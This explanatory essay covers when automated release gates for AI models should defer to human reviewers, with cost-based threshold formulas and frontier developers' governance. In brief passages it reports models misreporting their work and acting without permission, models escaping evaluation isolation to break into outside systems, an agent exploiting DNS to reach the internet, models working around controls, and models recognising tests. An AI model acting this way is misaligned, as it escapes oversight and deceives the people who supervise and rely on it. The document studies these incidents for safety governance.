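# When an Automated Release Gate Should Defer to Human Reviewers

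## What a release gate decides and what deferral means

A release gate is an automated rule that uses test results to approve a new AI system for release, block it, or refer the decision to a person. Software companies have long run similar checks on ordinary code, where a test gives the same result each time. Systems built on language models are harder to check because their answers vary from run to run, the scoring often relies on another model, and a few hundred test conversations have to represent the far larger number that real users will have. The evidence for a release is therefore often uncertain, so the gate needs a rule for handling uncertain evidence.

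The candidate is the system under test. It may be a new model, a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training), a fine-tune (an existing model trained further on examples of one job), or only a new version of the instructions and tools around a model. A gate defers when it passes the decision about a candidate to human reviewers.

The idea that a machine may decline to answer came from character recognition in the 1950s. VisionBib's annotated bibliography, *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, credits a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow with introducing rejection into classification. Chow's design had one output channel for each character and another for rejection. The same work is the source of Chow's rule, which sets the point of refusal from the penalties assigned to errors and refusals. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys later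 work, including systems that keep the cases they can handle and leave a small remainder to a human expert. In this field, a "rejected" item is one on which the machine gave no answer, whereas most people would take a rejected release to be a blocked one.

### One candidate, from submission to verdict

Suppose an online retailer fine-tunes a language model on its past customer-service chats to replace the model it now uses. The team submits the candidate to the gate, which runs it through 400 test conversations. Most are ordinary requests about orders and refunds. Some last several turns, in some the user asks about a discount that does not exist, and in 40 the user tries to persuade the model to reveal another customer's personal data.

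*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a working release gate for a marketing assistant. For each test, the gate stores the answer, the request's route through the system, the sources and any faults. It then calculates five figures from these records, each with its own threshold. At least 80% of all cases must be free of faults. Multi-turn research cases must keep their context at least 90% of the time, and safety cases must pass at least 95% of the time. At least 80% of the answers that need a source must cite one, and at least 95% of responses must arrive within 15 seconds. The gate lets a build through if it meets every threshold and blocks it if any figure falls below 70% of its threshold. All other builds go to the engineers.

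Suppose the retailer's gate uses the same rule, and its candidate does well everywhere except on the 40 conversations about personal data, where it passes 36. This 90% pass rate is below the 95% threshold but far above the critical line of 66.5%, so the gate defers and a reviewer reads the four failed conversations.

More generally, someone must first define what makes a candidate unacceptable. The gate then uses the test results to estimate the probability that a candidate is unacceptable. It releases the candidate if this probability is below a release threshold and blocks it if the probability is above a higher block threshold. Probabilities between the two thresholds form the deferred region. If the thresholds are equal, there is no deferred region, and the gate releases or blocks every candidate.

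Commercial fine-tuning services have used two-verdict gates. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes tests in 13 safety categories, each with a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model if too many examples fail in any one category. (OpenAI is winding the platform down and has closed it to new users.) Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4 models, describes simulated conversations with the candidate and a final assessment of deployable or not deployable. A customer whose model fails learns which categories of harm caused the failure and can change the training data and resubmit. Neither procedure includes human review of borderline models.

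A gate can also return a verdict of "not evaluable", which is the right one when the test itself has failed. Suppose the model that scores the personal-data conversations times out on 30 of the 40, and the other ten are all passes. The candidate gets a perfect score if the gate leaves the missing scores out of the average and a very low one if it enters them as zeros, but both results are artefacts of a broken test. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) treats "not evaluable" as separate from review and from blocking. Keeping it separate from deferral is useful because a reviewer who receives such a candidate has no more evidence than the gate had. It is usually more sensible to repair the test and run it again.

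### What a single pass mark hides

Checking a score against a pass mark does not show whether the evidence behind it is thin or, in the extreme case, missing. The retailer's candidate passed 36 of 40 conversations. Suppose a second candidate passes 360 of 400 such conversations. Both score 90% and miss the 95% mark. But the 95% confidence interval for the first candidate runs from about 76% to 97%, so it may well meet the standard and mostly needs more tests. The interval for the second runs from about 87% to 93%, which is evidence of a fault that its developers should fix.

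A deferred region does not solve this problem by itself. Under the rule the retailer borrowed, both candidates fall in this region because it depends on how far a score is from the threshold, not on how many cases produced it. The reviewer sees the same score for both candidates, even though they call for different responses.

Too few tests can also make a candidate look better than it is. Two of Maiorano's evaluation runs used a reduced set of 13 tests, passed all of them and received the same verdict as runs with 133. A perfect score on 13 tests is compatible with a true success rate of about 75%, which is below the gate's threshold of 80%. These were diagnostic runs and perhaps nobody relied on them for a release, but the verdict alone does not distinguish them from the fuller runs. Microsoft's records contain even less detail, since the service logs only the final assessment and not whether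 a blocked model failed narrowly or by a wide margin.

### Judging a case and judging a candidate

A gate makes judgements on two levels. On the lower level it marks one test case: did the model refuse to give out the address? On the upper level it judges the candidate from all the marks together. Deferral can happen on either. A scoring model that cannot make sense of one conversation may pass it to a person, who marks it and hands it back, and the gate then goes on to its verdict without anyone having reviewed the candidate. When the gate defers the candidate, a person decides on the release. (A customer-service model may also hand a difficult customer over to a human agent once it is in use. That is a feature of the product and has no bearing on the gate's verdict.)

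The distinction matters because most research on the reject option concerns single inputs, such as one medical scan or one loan application. Applying it to releases means treating the candidate and its whole test record as the single input. An error rate for individual cases therefore can't be used as an error rate for release verdicts. A scoring model that errs on 5% of cases might still lead to the right verdict on every candidate if its errors are scattered and the thresholds allow for them, or to the wrong verdict every time if the errors all fall in the one category that determines the verdict.

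A gate's mark on a single case depends on what the gate measures. In a calibration study of 60 cases, Maiorano compared the gate's marks with those of a language model acting as judge and found agreement barely above chance (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The gate counted slow answers and misrouted requests as faults, which the judge could not detect because it had only the text of the answer. The judge also detected poor content that the gate's structural checks had missed.

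The bluntest way to combine many marks into one verdict is a veto, where a single failed case blocks the candidate. This suits faults that nobody would tolerate even once and that a check can detect almost without error. It works poorly with a less reliable check. If the check wrongly fails 1% of good answers, independently from case to case, an acceptable candidate has less than a 2% chance of getting through 400 cases without a false alarm.

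A threshold on an overall pass rate allows for occasional faults, but it can also hide many failures in one category. If the retailer's candidate gave away personal data in 20 of the 40 attempts and made no other mistake, it would still pass 95% of the 400 conversations. Setting a separate threshold for each category prevents this. A real example is Maiorano's first two runs, in which every task succeeded, context was preserved throughout and safety was 97%, but only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. The gate blocked both builds, but it would have released them without the citation measure.

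When a gate requires a pass in every category, each category gives an acceptable candidate another chance to fail by accident. With 13 categories and a 2% chance of a false failure in each, such a candidate fails somewhere about 23% of the time, assuming independence. Deferrals accumulate the same way. Under the rule that Zeloni and colleagues use, one case that needs manual review sends the whole candidate to manual review, unless another case blocks it. If 5% of cases need review, a gate with 50 test cases will defer about 92% of the candidates it does not block. This rule is defensible for a consultancy whose staff must answer for each release. A team that ships every day would probably have to let people settle the unclear cases before computing the rates.

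### Frequent releases and rare ones

A gate's past results are more informative about the next candidate when the candidates are similar. Maiorano's gate ran 38 times in four weeks, over more than 20 releases of a single assistant. OpenAI's service makes a checkpoint after each pass through the training data and keeps the last three, so one job can yield three closely related candidates. In cases like these, a team can count how often the gate was wrong about past candidates with known outcomes and adjust the thresholds.

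A new frontier model, one at the leading edge of what AI can do, has few predecessors and may have abilities that none of them had. Suppose a developer has released ten such models and none turned out to be unacceptable. There is little reason to think that the eleventh would be a draw from the same population, but even if it were, that record would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of unacceptable models as high as 26%.

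Hendrickx and colleagues name two reasons to abstain that apply here. Ambiguity rejection applies when the available features do not separate the classes, so that acceptable and unacceptable candidates look alike. More data of the same kind may not help. Novelty rejection applies when a new item is too unlike past examples for a prediction to be reliable. A routine fine-tune will mostly raise problems of ambiguity, and a borderline score gives some warning of them. A frontier model raises the problem of novelty, which the score may not reveal, because a rule can produce a high confidence score for something far outside the examples it was based on. The survey describes a filter that examines items before the predictor does and holds back unfamiliar ones. For a release gate, this could be a simple rule that sends any new base model to human reviewers, whatever its test scores.

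Frequent releases do not guarantee good statistics either. Maiorano's set of tests grew from 59 to 133 over the four weeks, and the task success rate drifted down, which the paper attributes to harder tests. A score of 97% in the last week is therefore not comparable to 97% in the first. The gate also blocked only two of the 38 runs. These were the first two, and both showed the same citation fault, so the data may contain only one independent example of a bad build.

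### Counting errors and deferrals

Suppose that a gate has handled 100 candidates, all of them evaluable, and that the truth about each has since come out.

| Gate's verdict | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 62 | 2 | 64 |
| Block | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Defer | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two unacceptable candidates the gate released are false releases, and the four acceptable ones it stopped are false blocks. Coverage is the share of candidates the gate decides without a person, here 80%, and the deferral rate is the remaining 20%. Selective risk is the error rate among the candidates the gate decides itself, here six errors in 80 decisions, or 7.5%.

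*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives general definitions of coverage and selective risk. Let g be 1 when the system decides and 0 when it abstains, and let ℓ be the loss from a decision, which in the simplest case is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the expected value of g, and selective risk is the expected value of g × ℓ divided by coverage. This division gives the average loss per decision, which deferral can lower. If this gate had also released the 20 deferred candidates, it would have made 12 errors in 100 decisions, a risk of 12%. The gate could also lower its selective risk by deferring nearly everything, so selective risk means little without coverage.

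It also counts a false release and a false block equally, though they are seldom equally bad. Even the false release rate alone depends on the denominator. The two false releases in the table are 3% of all the candidates the gate released and 10% of all the unacceptable candidates it received.

The table is hard to fill in. False blocks rarely come to light because blocked candidates never reach users. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, probably describes one. A user had retrained a model with the same data, seed and settings as one that had earlier passed the safety tests, and the new model failed them. The reply was that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, which suggests that the gate was at fault. False releases can also stay hidden. Maiorano reports that no build that passed the gate led to a block in a later run, but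 that finding relies on the gate's own criteria. The gate's coverage was 100%, since none of the 38 runs ended in the middle verdict, and its selective risk is unknown.

These measures don't cover what happens to the 20 deferred candidates, six of which are unacceptable. If reviewers stop four of the six and approve two, their miss rate is one third, and four unacceptable candidates reach users, including two that the gate released. If reviewers approve everything, eight reach users, the same number as if the gate had released all the deferred candidates. Reviewers may have time for only 10 of the 20, or they may start rubber-stamping, which means approving candidates without really inspecting them. A team that notices either problem has a reason to build candidates that the gate will defer.

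## Which releases an automated gate may settle alone

Some release candidates should go to human reviewers whatever their test scores. Before setting a threshold, the team needs to list the kinds of release that the gate may approve by itself. It should base that list on facts available before testing starts: the worst harm the candidate could do, whether the team could withdraw it, how many similar candidates the team has released, and whether the team would find out about a mistake.

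### Four tests for delegating a release

The worst plausible outcome for the retailer's chatbot is probably a leak of customers' personal data, which would be expensive, but the company would survive it. Frontier developers consider larger harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties on advanced models, covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. At that scale even a very small error rate is too high, and there have been too few frontier releases to show that any gate's error rate is even that low.

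Reversibility depends first on how people get the model. A company that hosts its model can switch back to the previous version within minutes. It cannot do this after publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone may have copied them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this reason for postponing an open model in 2025: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Outsiders can also retrain published weights to remove the model's refusals, so tests of the submitted model may not cover the versions people end up running. Even when a model is hosted, withdrawing it does not undo the harm it has already caused. If the retailer's chatbot leaks addresses, they remain exposed after the retailer withdraws it.

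The number of comparable past cases depends on what has changed, and even a small change can leave none. Suppose the retailer lets its chatbot issue refunds. The weights stay the same and the edit may be a few lines long, but the earlier releases provide no evidence about how the model handles money. Similarly, OpenAI's reasons for revising a published risk assessment include new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk.

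Finally, whether a gate may settle a release alone also depends on whether anyone would find out that it had been wrong. Customers complain when a refund never arrives, but they are much less likely to notice that an agent has misreported its own work. If false releases stay hidden, a bad gate appears reliable and the team has no reason to take away its authority.

The first two tests should count most, because collecting more data does not change their results. If the worst harm is catastrophic, or serious and permanent, a person should approve the release. If precedents and feedback are missing, the team can collect them. For a few months, people could make every decision while the gate records its own verdicts where they can't see them, and the team could then compare the verdicts with the decisions. This would also expose some false blocks, since people would release some candidates that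 the gate would have stopped.

A gate that isn't allowed to release a candidate may still block it. A false block usually causes a delay and an appeal, whereas a false release can do far more harm. The main exception is a candidate that repairs a fault in a system already in use, because blocking it leaves the fault in place.

### Who signs off at a frontier developer

OpenAI uses the evaluations it can run at scale in roughly this one-sided way. Before deploying a model covered by the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it runs these tests to measure proxies for dangerous abilities. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that the model may have reached a new risk tier. In cyber offence, for example, a model reaches the top tier if it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

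Some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a tier, but a high score does not establish that it has. OpenAI therefore also considers attempts by human experts to make the model misbehave, consultations with specialists, and costly third-party evaluations. The final determination is a judgement based on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, divides the decision among three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, leaders from different parts of the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a model with "High" capability. A model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or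 not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. An automated gate could use this record. For example, if reviewers approved a hosted model on the assumption that it had no access to payment systems, the gate can check that assumption for each new candidate and send the candidate back to them if it no longer holds.

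When OpenAI releases an update to an approved model, it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations to find out whether the update needs more safeguards or a revised risk report. These evaluations are probably the easiest part of the procedure to hand to an automated gate.

### When nobody can rule a danger out

Tests for dangerous capabilities are often inconclusive. A model may do well enough to worry its developers without showing that it could, say, guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Human reviewers will lack that evidence too, so they need a default decision for such cases.

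When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy matched sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to capability thresholds. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but unlike with every earlier model, it could not rule this out. It therefore released the model under ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, instead of blocking the release. These safeguards included tighter security against theft of the weights and classifiers to block a narrow class of weapons-related conversations. At the time, the policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer.

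In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which leaves more to the decision-maker's judgement. Its policy still allows action before the evidence is complete. The policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research applies whether Anthropic has observed the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing of November 2026, the company said it had met this threshold based on what it expected from future models.

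OpenAI has likewise treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. It regards the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to prompt and equip the model. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that by December 2025 the company was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a high risk.

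In August 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, and it paused some model work and introduced new safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). After more evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Acting early was right in this case, but we can't tell from one case how often it would be.

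The default is less useful if developers can't rule out a danger for any new model, because the precaution then applies to all of them and the capability test no longer separates one candidate from another. This is more likely when models can recognise tests, since a low score is then weaker evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability. An automated gate may then be more useful for checking the safeguards, for instance whether the classifiers are running and how many known attacks they stop.

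### The withdrawn release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Zeff (2026) first reported the decision in the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing hard tasks unaided. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

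Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The two reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model or cancelled it. Cancellation fits better with the plan Zeff describes, in which the company would work on the safety of later models instead. Both reports attribute the decision to OpenAI without naming a person or committee that made it.

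A gate could have caught both regressions if someone had written a rule against getting worse on either measure. It is less clear whether the gate could have decided what to do about them. According to Beaumont, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent useful but can also lead it to exceed its limits, so somebody has to decide, at least the first time, how much unauthorised behaviour to accept in exchange for persistence. The team can then turn that decision into a threshold for the next candidate.

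### Internal use as a release

A check before the public launch comes too late to prevent some harms. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review assesses the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and the board committee has oversight. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the document in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

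During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without an internet connection. If its monitors detect that a model has gained internet access, the system calls security staff and stops the work automatically. A central control can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

An incident on 20 September suggests why an automatic stop is useful. An agent in training exploited a fault in the network's DNS, the system that matches names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. Most of the delay came after the alert reached a human. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

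Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before internal deployment, the company tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily they can monitor it, partly by replaying records of past coding work. Before external release, it adds more safety evaluations, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testers. Staff also review the alerts from the internal stage. Each stage thus produces evidence for the next decision, which helps when there are few past models to compare with.

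Permission for internal use also has to be revocable. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of one long-running model after incidents in which it worked around controls, and rebuilt the safeguards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues for an earlier check, during training. Developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward.

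A fixed testing period would make it harder to rush the internal stage. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer could use a checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days after filing its hash with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the developer could not quietly substitute another version. A legislature would set the period at 10 days to start and might raise it to 90, because faults involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents take longer to appear.

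The rule would apply once any checkpoint in a model family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. Training could continue during the wait, partly because a ban would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Someone would still have to judge the results at the end, because a model can go through 90 days of testing without becoming any safer.

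Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a longer wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with developers holding off for 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to 14 days. His main aim is to slow the loop in which models help to build their successors. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. This is a fair objection to the wait as a way to slow AI progress, but the estimates don't show whether 14 or 60 days would be enough to find a serious fault, which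 is what matters for a release decision.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) accepts the wait but wants the model to be public during it. Under his amendment, no model could help build its successor until it had been available to users for at least 90 days. As AdamYedidia (2026) summarises the argument in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, public release is risky, but less so than using a model to build a more powerful one, so a developer that lacks the confidence to release a model should not use it to build its successor. This is persuasive about research use, but less so for a model with Critical cyber abilities, since public release also gives access to people who want to misuse them. A period of restricted internal use, excluding AI research, would reduce both risks.

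### Speed and consistency against accountability

Letting a gate decide alone is most attractive when releases are frequent. A reviewer who spent a day on each run of Maiorano's gate would have needed nearly eight weeks to review four weeks of runs. A gate also applies the same rule the day before a product launch as on any other day, and the team can agree on that rule before it knows whose product will be held up. Consistency helps less if the rule is wrong, because the gate then repeats the mistake every time, and nobody may notice when there are few past cases.

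Human sign-off at least identifies someone who could have refused the release. When a gate decides alone, responsibility falls on the person who set the threshold, who may never have seen the candidate or imagined one like it. But sign-off by a developer's own staff does not satisfy everyone. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

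Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* also expressed both approval and unease. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, and Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield called for government-led regulation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

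Their concern arguably applies more to approvals than to refusals. A company that withholds a model bears much of the loss itself, but much of the harm from releasing a dangerous one falls on others. Outside review is therefore most valuable when the developer wants to release. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines Amodei's proposals, which include auditing and embedded evaluators with access like that of employees.

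In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first request of its kind before a launch. OpenAI agreed, and customers needed government clearance to use the model, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

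### Legal duties on the decision

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law lets developers choose the decision-maker. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

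The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. Its article on human oversight covers people supervising high-risk systems in use and does not require a person to approve each model release. OpenAI assigns oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

Official commitments in the United States are voluntary. A June 2026 executive order set up a process for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release, but it disclaimed any licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggest that the government can have more influence than that wording implies. In the September 2026 White House accord, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year,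 Reuters reported in December. The accord affects who checks a developer's work more than who approves a release.

### Routing by type of release

None of these rules appears to forbid automated approval outright, so the developer mostly decides which releases go to human reviewers. The table applies the four tests to common types of release. A candidate that fits two rows should follow the stricter one.

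| Type of release | Main consideration | What the gate may do alone | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a version already approved and in recent use | Known behaviour, easy to undo | Release | Review afterwards |
| Routine prompt change or fine-tune of an approved hosted model, with no new access | Limited harm, many precedents | Release or block | Deferred candidates |
| Approved model with new tools, data or users | Earlier results may not apply | Block | First releases, until there are enough precedents |
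| Urgent repair to a system in use | A false block prolongs the fault | Run the essential tests | Early release of one named version for one purpose |
| Published weights of a model with limited capabilities | Cannot be undone | Block | Every release |
| New frontier model for internal use | Severe harm possible before launch, few precedents | Block, or stop the model during use | Every release, after a minimum testing period |
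| New frontier model, hosted for the public | Severe harm possible, few precedents | Block | Every release, with outside testing |
| Published weights of a frontier model | Severe harm possible, cannot be undone | Block | Every release, with independent review before publication |

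## Setting the thresholds from the costs of error and review

When a gate is allowed to decide a release on its own, its two thresholds should depend on the harm from mistakes and the burden of review. The gate should defer often if a false release would be disastrous and a review takes an hour, and rarely or never if reviews are slow and mistakes are easy to undo. Chow's rule calculates the thresholds from these two factors.

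### Chow's rule

In papers from 1957 and 1970, Chow worked out when a machine should refuse to answer. Suppose an error costs 1 and a refusal costs c. If the machine's best guess is right with probability q, guessing costs 1 − q on average, so the machine should refuse whenever 1 − q exceeds c. At c = 0.2, it answers only when its best guess is at least 80% likely to be right. With two possible answers, refusing makes sense only if c is below 0.5, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

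When there are two possible answers, the machine gives the first if its probability of being right, p, is above 1 − c, gives the second if p is below c, and refuses in between. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that the machine therefore doesn't need an exact value of p. At c = 0.2, for example, it gives the first answer whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A release gate likewise needs an accurate p mainly near its two thresholds.

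Chow charged the same price for every error, so the gate needs a version with separate prices for false releases and false blocks.

### Thresholds with perfect reviewers

Let p be the probability that the candidate is unacceptable, given its test results. Suppose the retailer puts the cost of a false release at 100, a false block at 10 and a review at 2. Only the ratios matter. If a review costs the equivalent of one day's work, a false block costs five days and a false release 50. The cost of a review should include the delay it causes as well as the reviewer's time.

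Assume that correct verdicts cost nothing and, for now, that reviewers never make mistakes. The average cost of each choice is then:

- Release: 100p, because the candidate is unacceptable with probability p.
- Block: 10(1 − p), because it is acceptable with probability 1 − p.
- Defer: 2, whatever p is.

Releasing has a lower expected cost than deferring when 100p < 2, or p < 0.02. Blocking has a lower expected cost than deferring when 10(1 − p) < 2, or p > 0.80. The gate should therefore release when p is below 0.02, block when it is above 0.80, and defer in between.

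For any costs, write R for a false release, B for a false block and c for a review:

release threshold = c / R

block threshold = 1 − c / B

A deferred region exists only if the release threshold is below the block threshold. Rearranging c/R < 1 − c/B gives c < RB / (R + B), which is 1,000/110, or about 9.1, for the retailer. Without reviewers, the gate would switch from releasing to blocking where 100p = 10(1 − p), at p = 0.091. An automatic verdict costs 9.1 on average at that point, more than at any other value of p, so a review that costs more than that isn't worthwhile for any candidate.

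### Thresholds with reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers approve some unacceptable candidates and block some acceptable ones. Let m be their miss rate and f their false-block rate, the share of acceptable deferred candidates that they block. Deferring then costs the review itself plus the average cost of the reviewers' mistakes:

c + pmR + (1 − p)fB

With m = 0.3 and f = 0.1, the average cost of review is 2 + 30p + (1 − p), or 3 + 29p. Releasing has a lower average cost than review when 100p < 3 + 29p, so 71p < 3 and p < 0.042. Blocking has a lower average cost than review when 10 − 10p < 3 + 29p, so 7 < 39p and p > 0.18. The table compares the average costs for five candidates.

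| p | Release | Block | Perfect review | Fallible review | Best choice with perfect reviewers | Best choice with fallible reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | 3.3 | Release | Release |
| 0.03 | 3 | 9.7 | 2 | 3.9 | Defer | Release |
| 0.10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5.9 | Defer | Defer |
| 0.40 | 40 | 6 | 2 | 14.6 | Defer | Block |
| 0.90 | 90 | 1 | 2 | 29.1 | Block | Block |

The block threshold moves much further than the release threshold, from 0.80 to 0.18. At p = 0.40, there is a 12% chance that the candidate is unacceptable and the reviewers approve it anyway. That alone costs 12 on average, twice as much as blocking. This result assumes that m is the same for every candidate. Reviewers who know that the gate estimated p at 0.40 may look harder, in which case the block threshold should be higher.

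The same steps with letters give the general formulas:

release threshold = (c + fB) / ((1 − m)R + fB)

block threshold = ((1 − f)B − c) / ((1 − f)B + mR)

To see whether any deferred region is left, compare the costs at p = B / (R + B), where an automatic verdict is most expensive. If a review doesn't pay there, it doesn't pay anywhere. Deferring is cheaper at that point when

c < (1 − m − f) × RB / (R + B)

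The factor 1 − m − f measures how well reviewers tell acceptable candidates from unacceptable ones. It is 1 for perfect reviewers and 0 for reviewers who toss a coin. For the retailer, with f still at 0.1, the condition is 2 < (0.9 − m) × 9.09, so m must be below 0.68. At m = 0.68, the release threshold (3/33) and the block threshold (7/77) both equal 0.091, so the gate should release candidates below 0.091, block those above it and defer none. A team therefore needs to estimate its reviewers' miss rate, which it can do by adding known bad candidates to the review queue. The miss rate tends to rise with workload.

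Doctors use the same algebra to decide whether to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews the method, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced. A doctor sends the patient home if the probability of disease is low, treats without testing if it is high, and tests in between. If the test is free, the two thresholds are the formulas above with c = 0, where m is the share of sick patients the test misses and f is the share of healthy patients it flags.

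*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested a rule of this kind on real data with simulated reviewers. A classifier predicted whether the Columbia River would be dangerously warm for salmon on a given day. A missed warm day cost 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. With perfect reviewers, deferral based on a learned estimate of the classifier's errors cut the cost to 0.567 a day. The cost was 1.563 when reviewers were right 70% of the time, even though the rule allowed for their mistakes. An automatic rule with a cost-adjusted threshold and no reviewers had a cost of 0.596.

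The deferral rule did so badly with poor reviewers partly because it compared review only with accepting the classifier's verdict, which switched at p = 0.5. It did not include the option of overruling that verdict without a review. A release gate should compare all three options. Before hiring reviewers, a team should check how much it could save by moving a single threshold.

### Limits in place of a price on review

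Some teams can't sensibly weigh a review against a false release, perhaps because they measure reviews in hours and false releases in harm to customers. They can instead set a limit on the deferral rate or on selective risk. The bounded-abstention model caps the deferral rate and minimises selective risk, while the bounded-improvement model caps selective risk and maximises coverage. In both models, selective risk can be an average cost that weights a false release more heavily than a false block.

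Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) prove in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that the best rule under either limit has the same form as Chow's. The gate calculates the average cost of its best automatic verdict on each candidate and defers the candidate if that cost is above a cut-off. In Chow's model, the cut-off is the cost of a review. In the other two models, the limit and the mix of candidates determine the cut-off.

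A capped deferral rate leads to this form because the best rule must first defer the candidates whose automatic verdicts would cost the most. Suppose a gate defers a candidate whose automatic verdict would cost 3 and decides another whose verdict costs 6. Swapping the two lowers the total cost by 3 without changing the number of deferrals.

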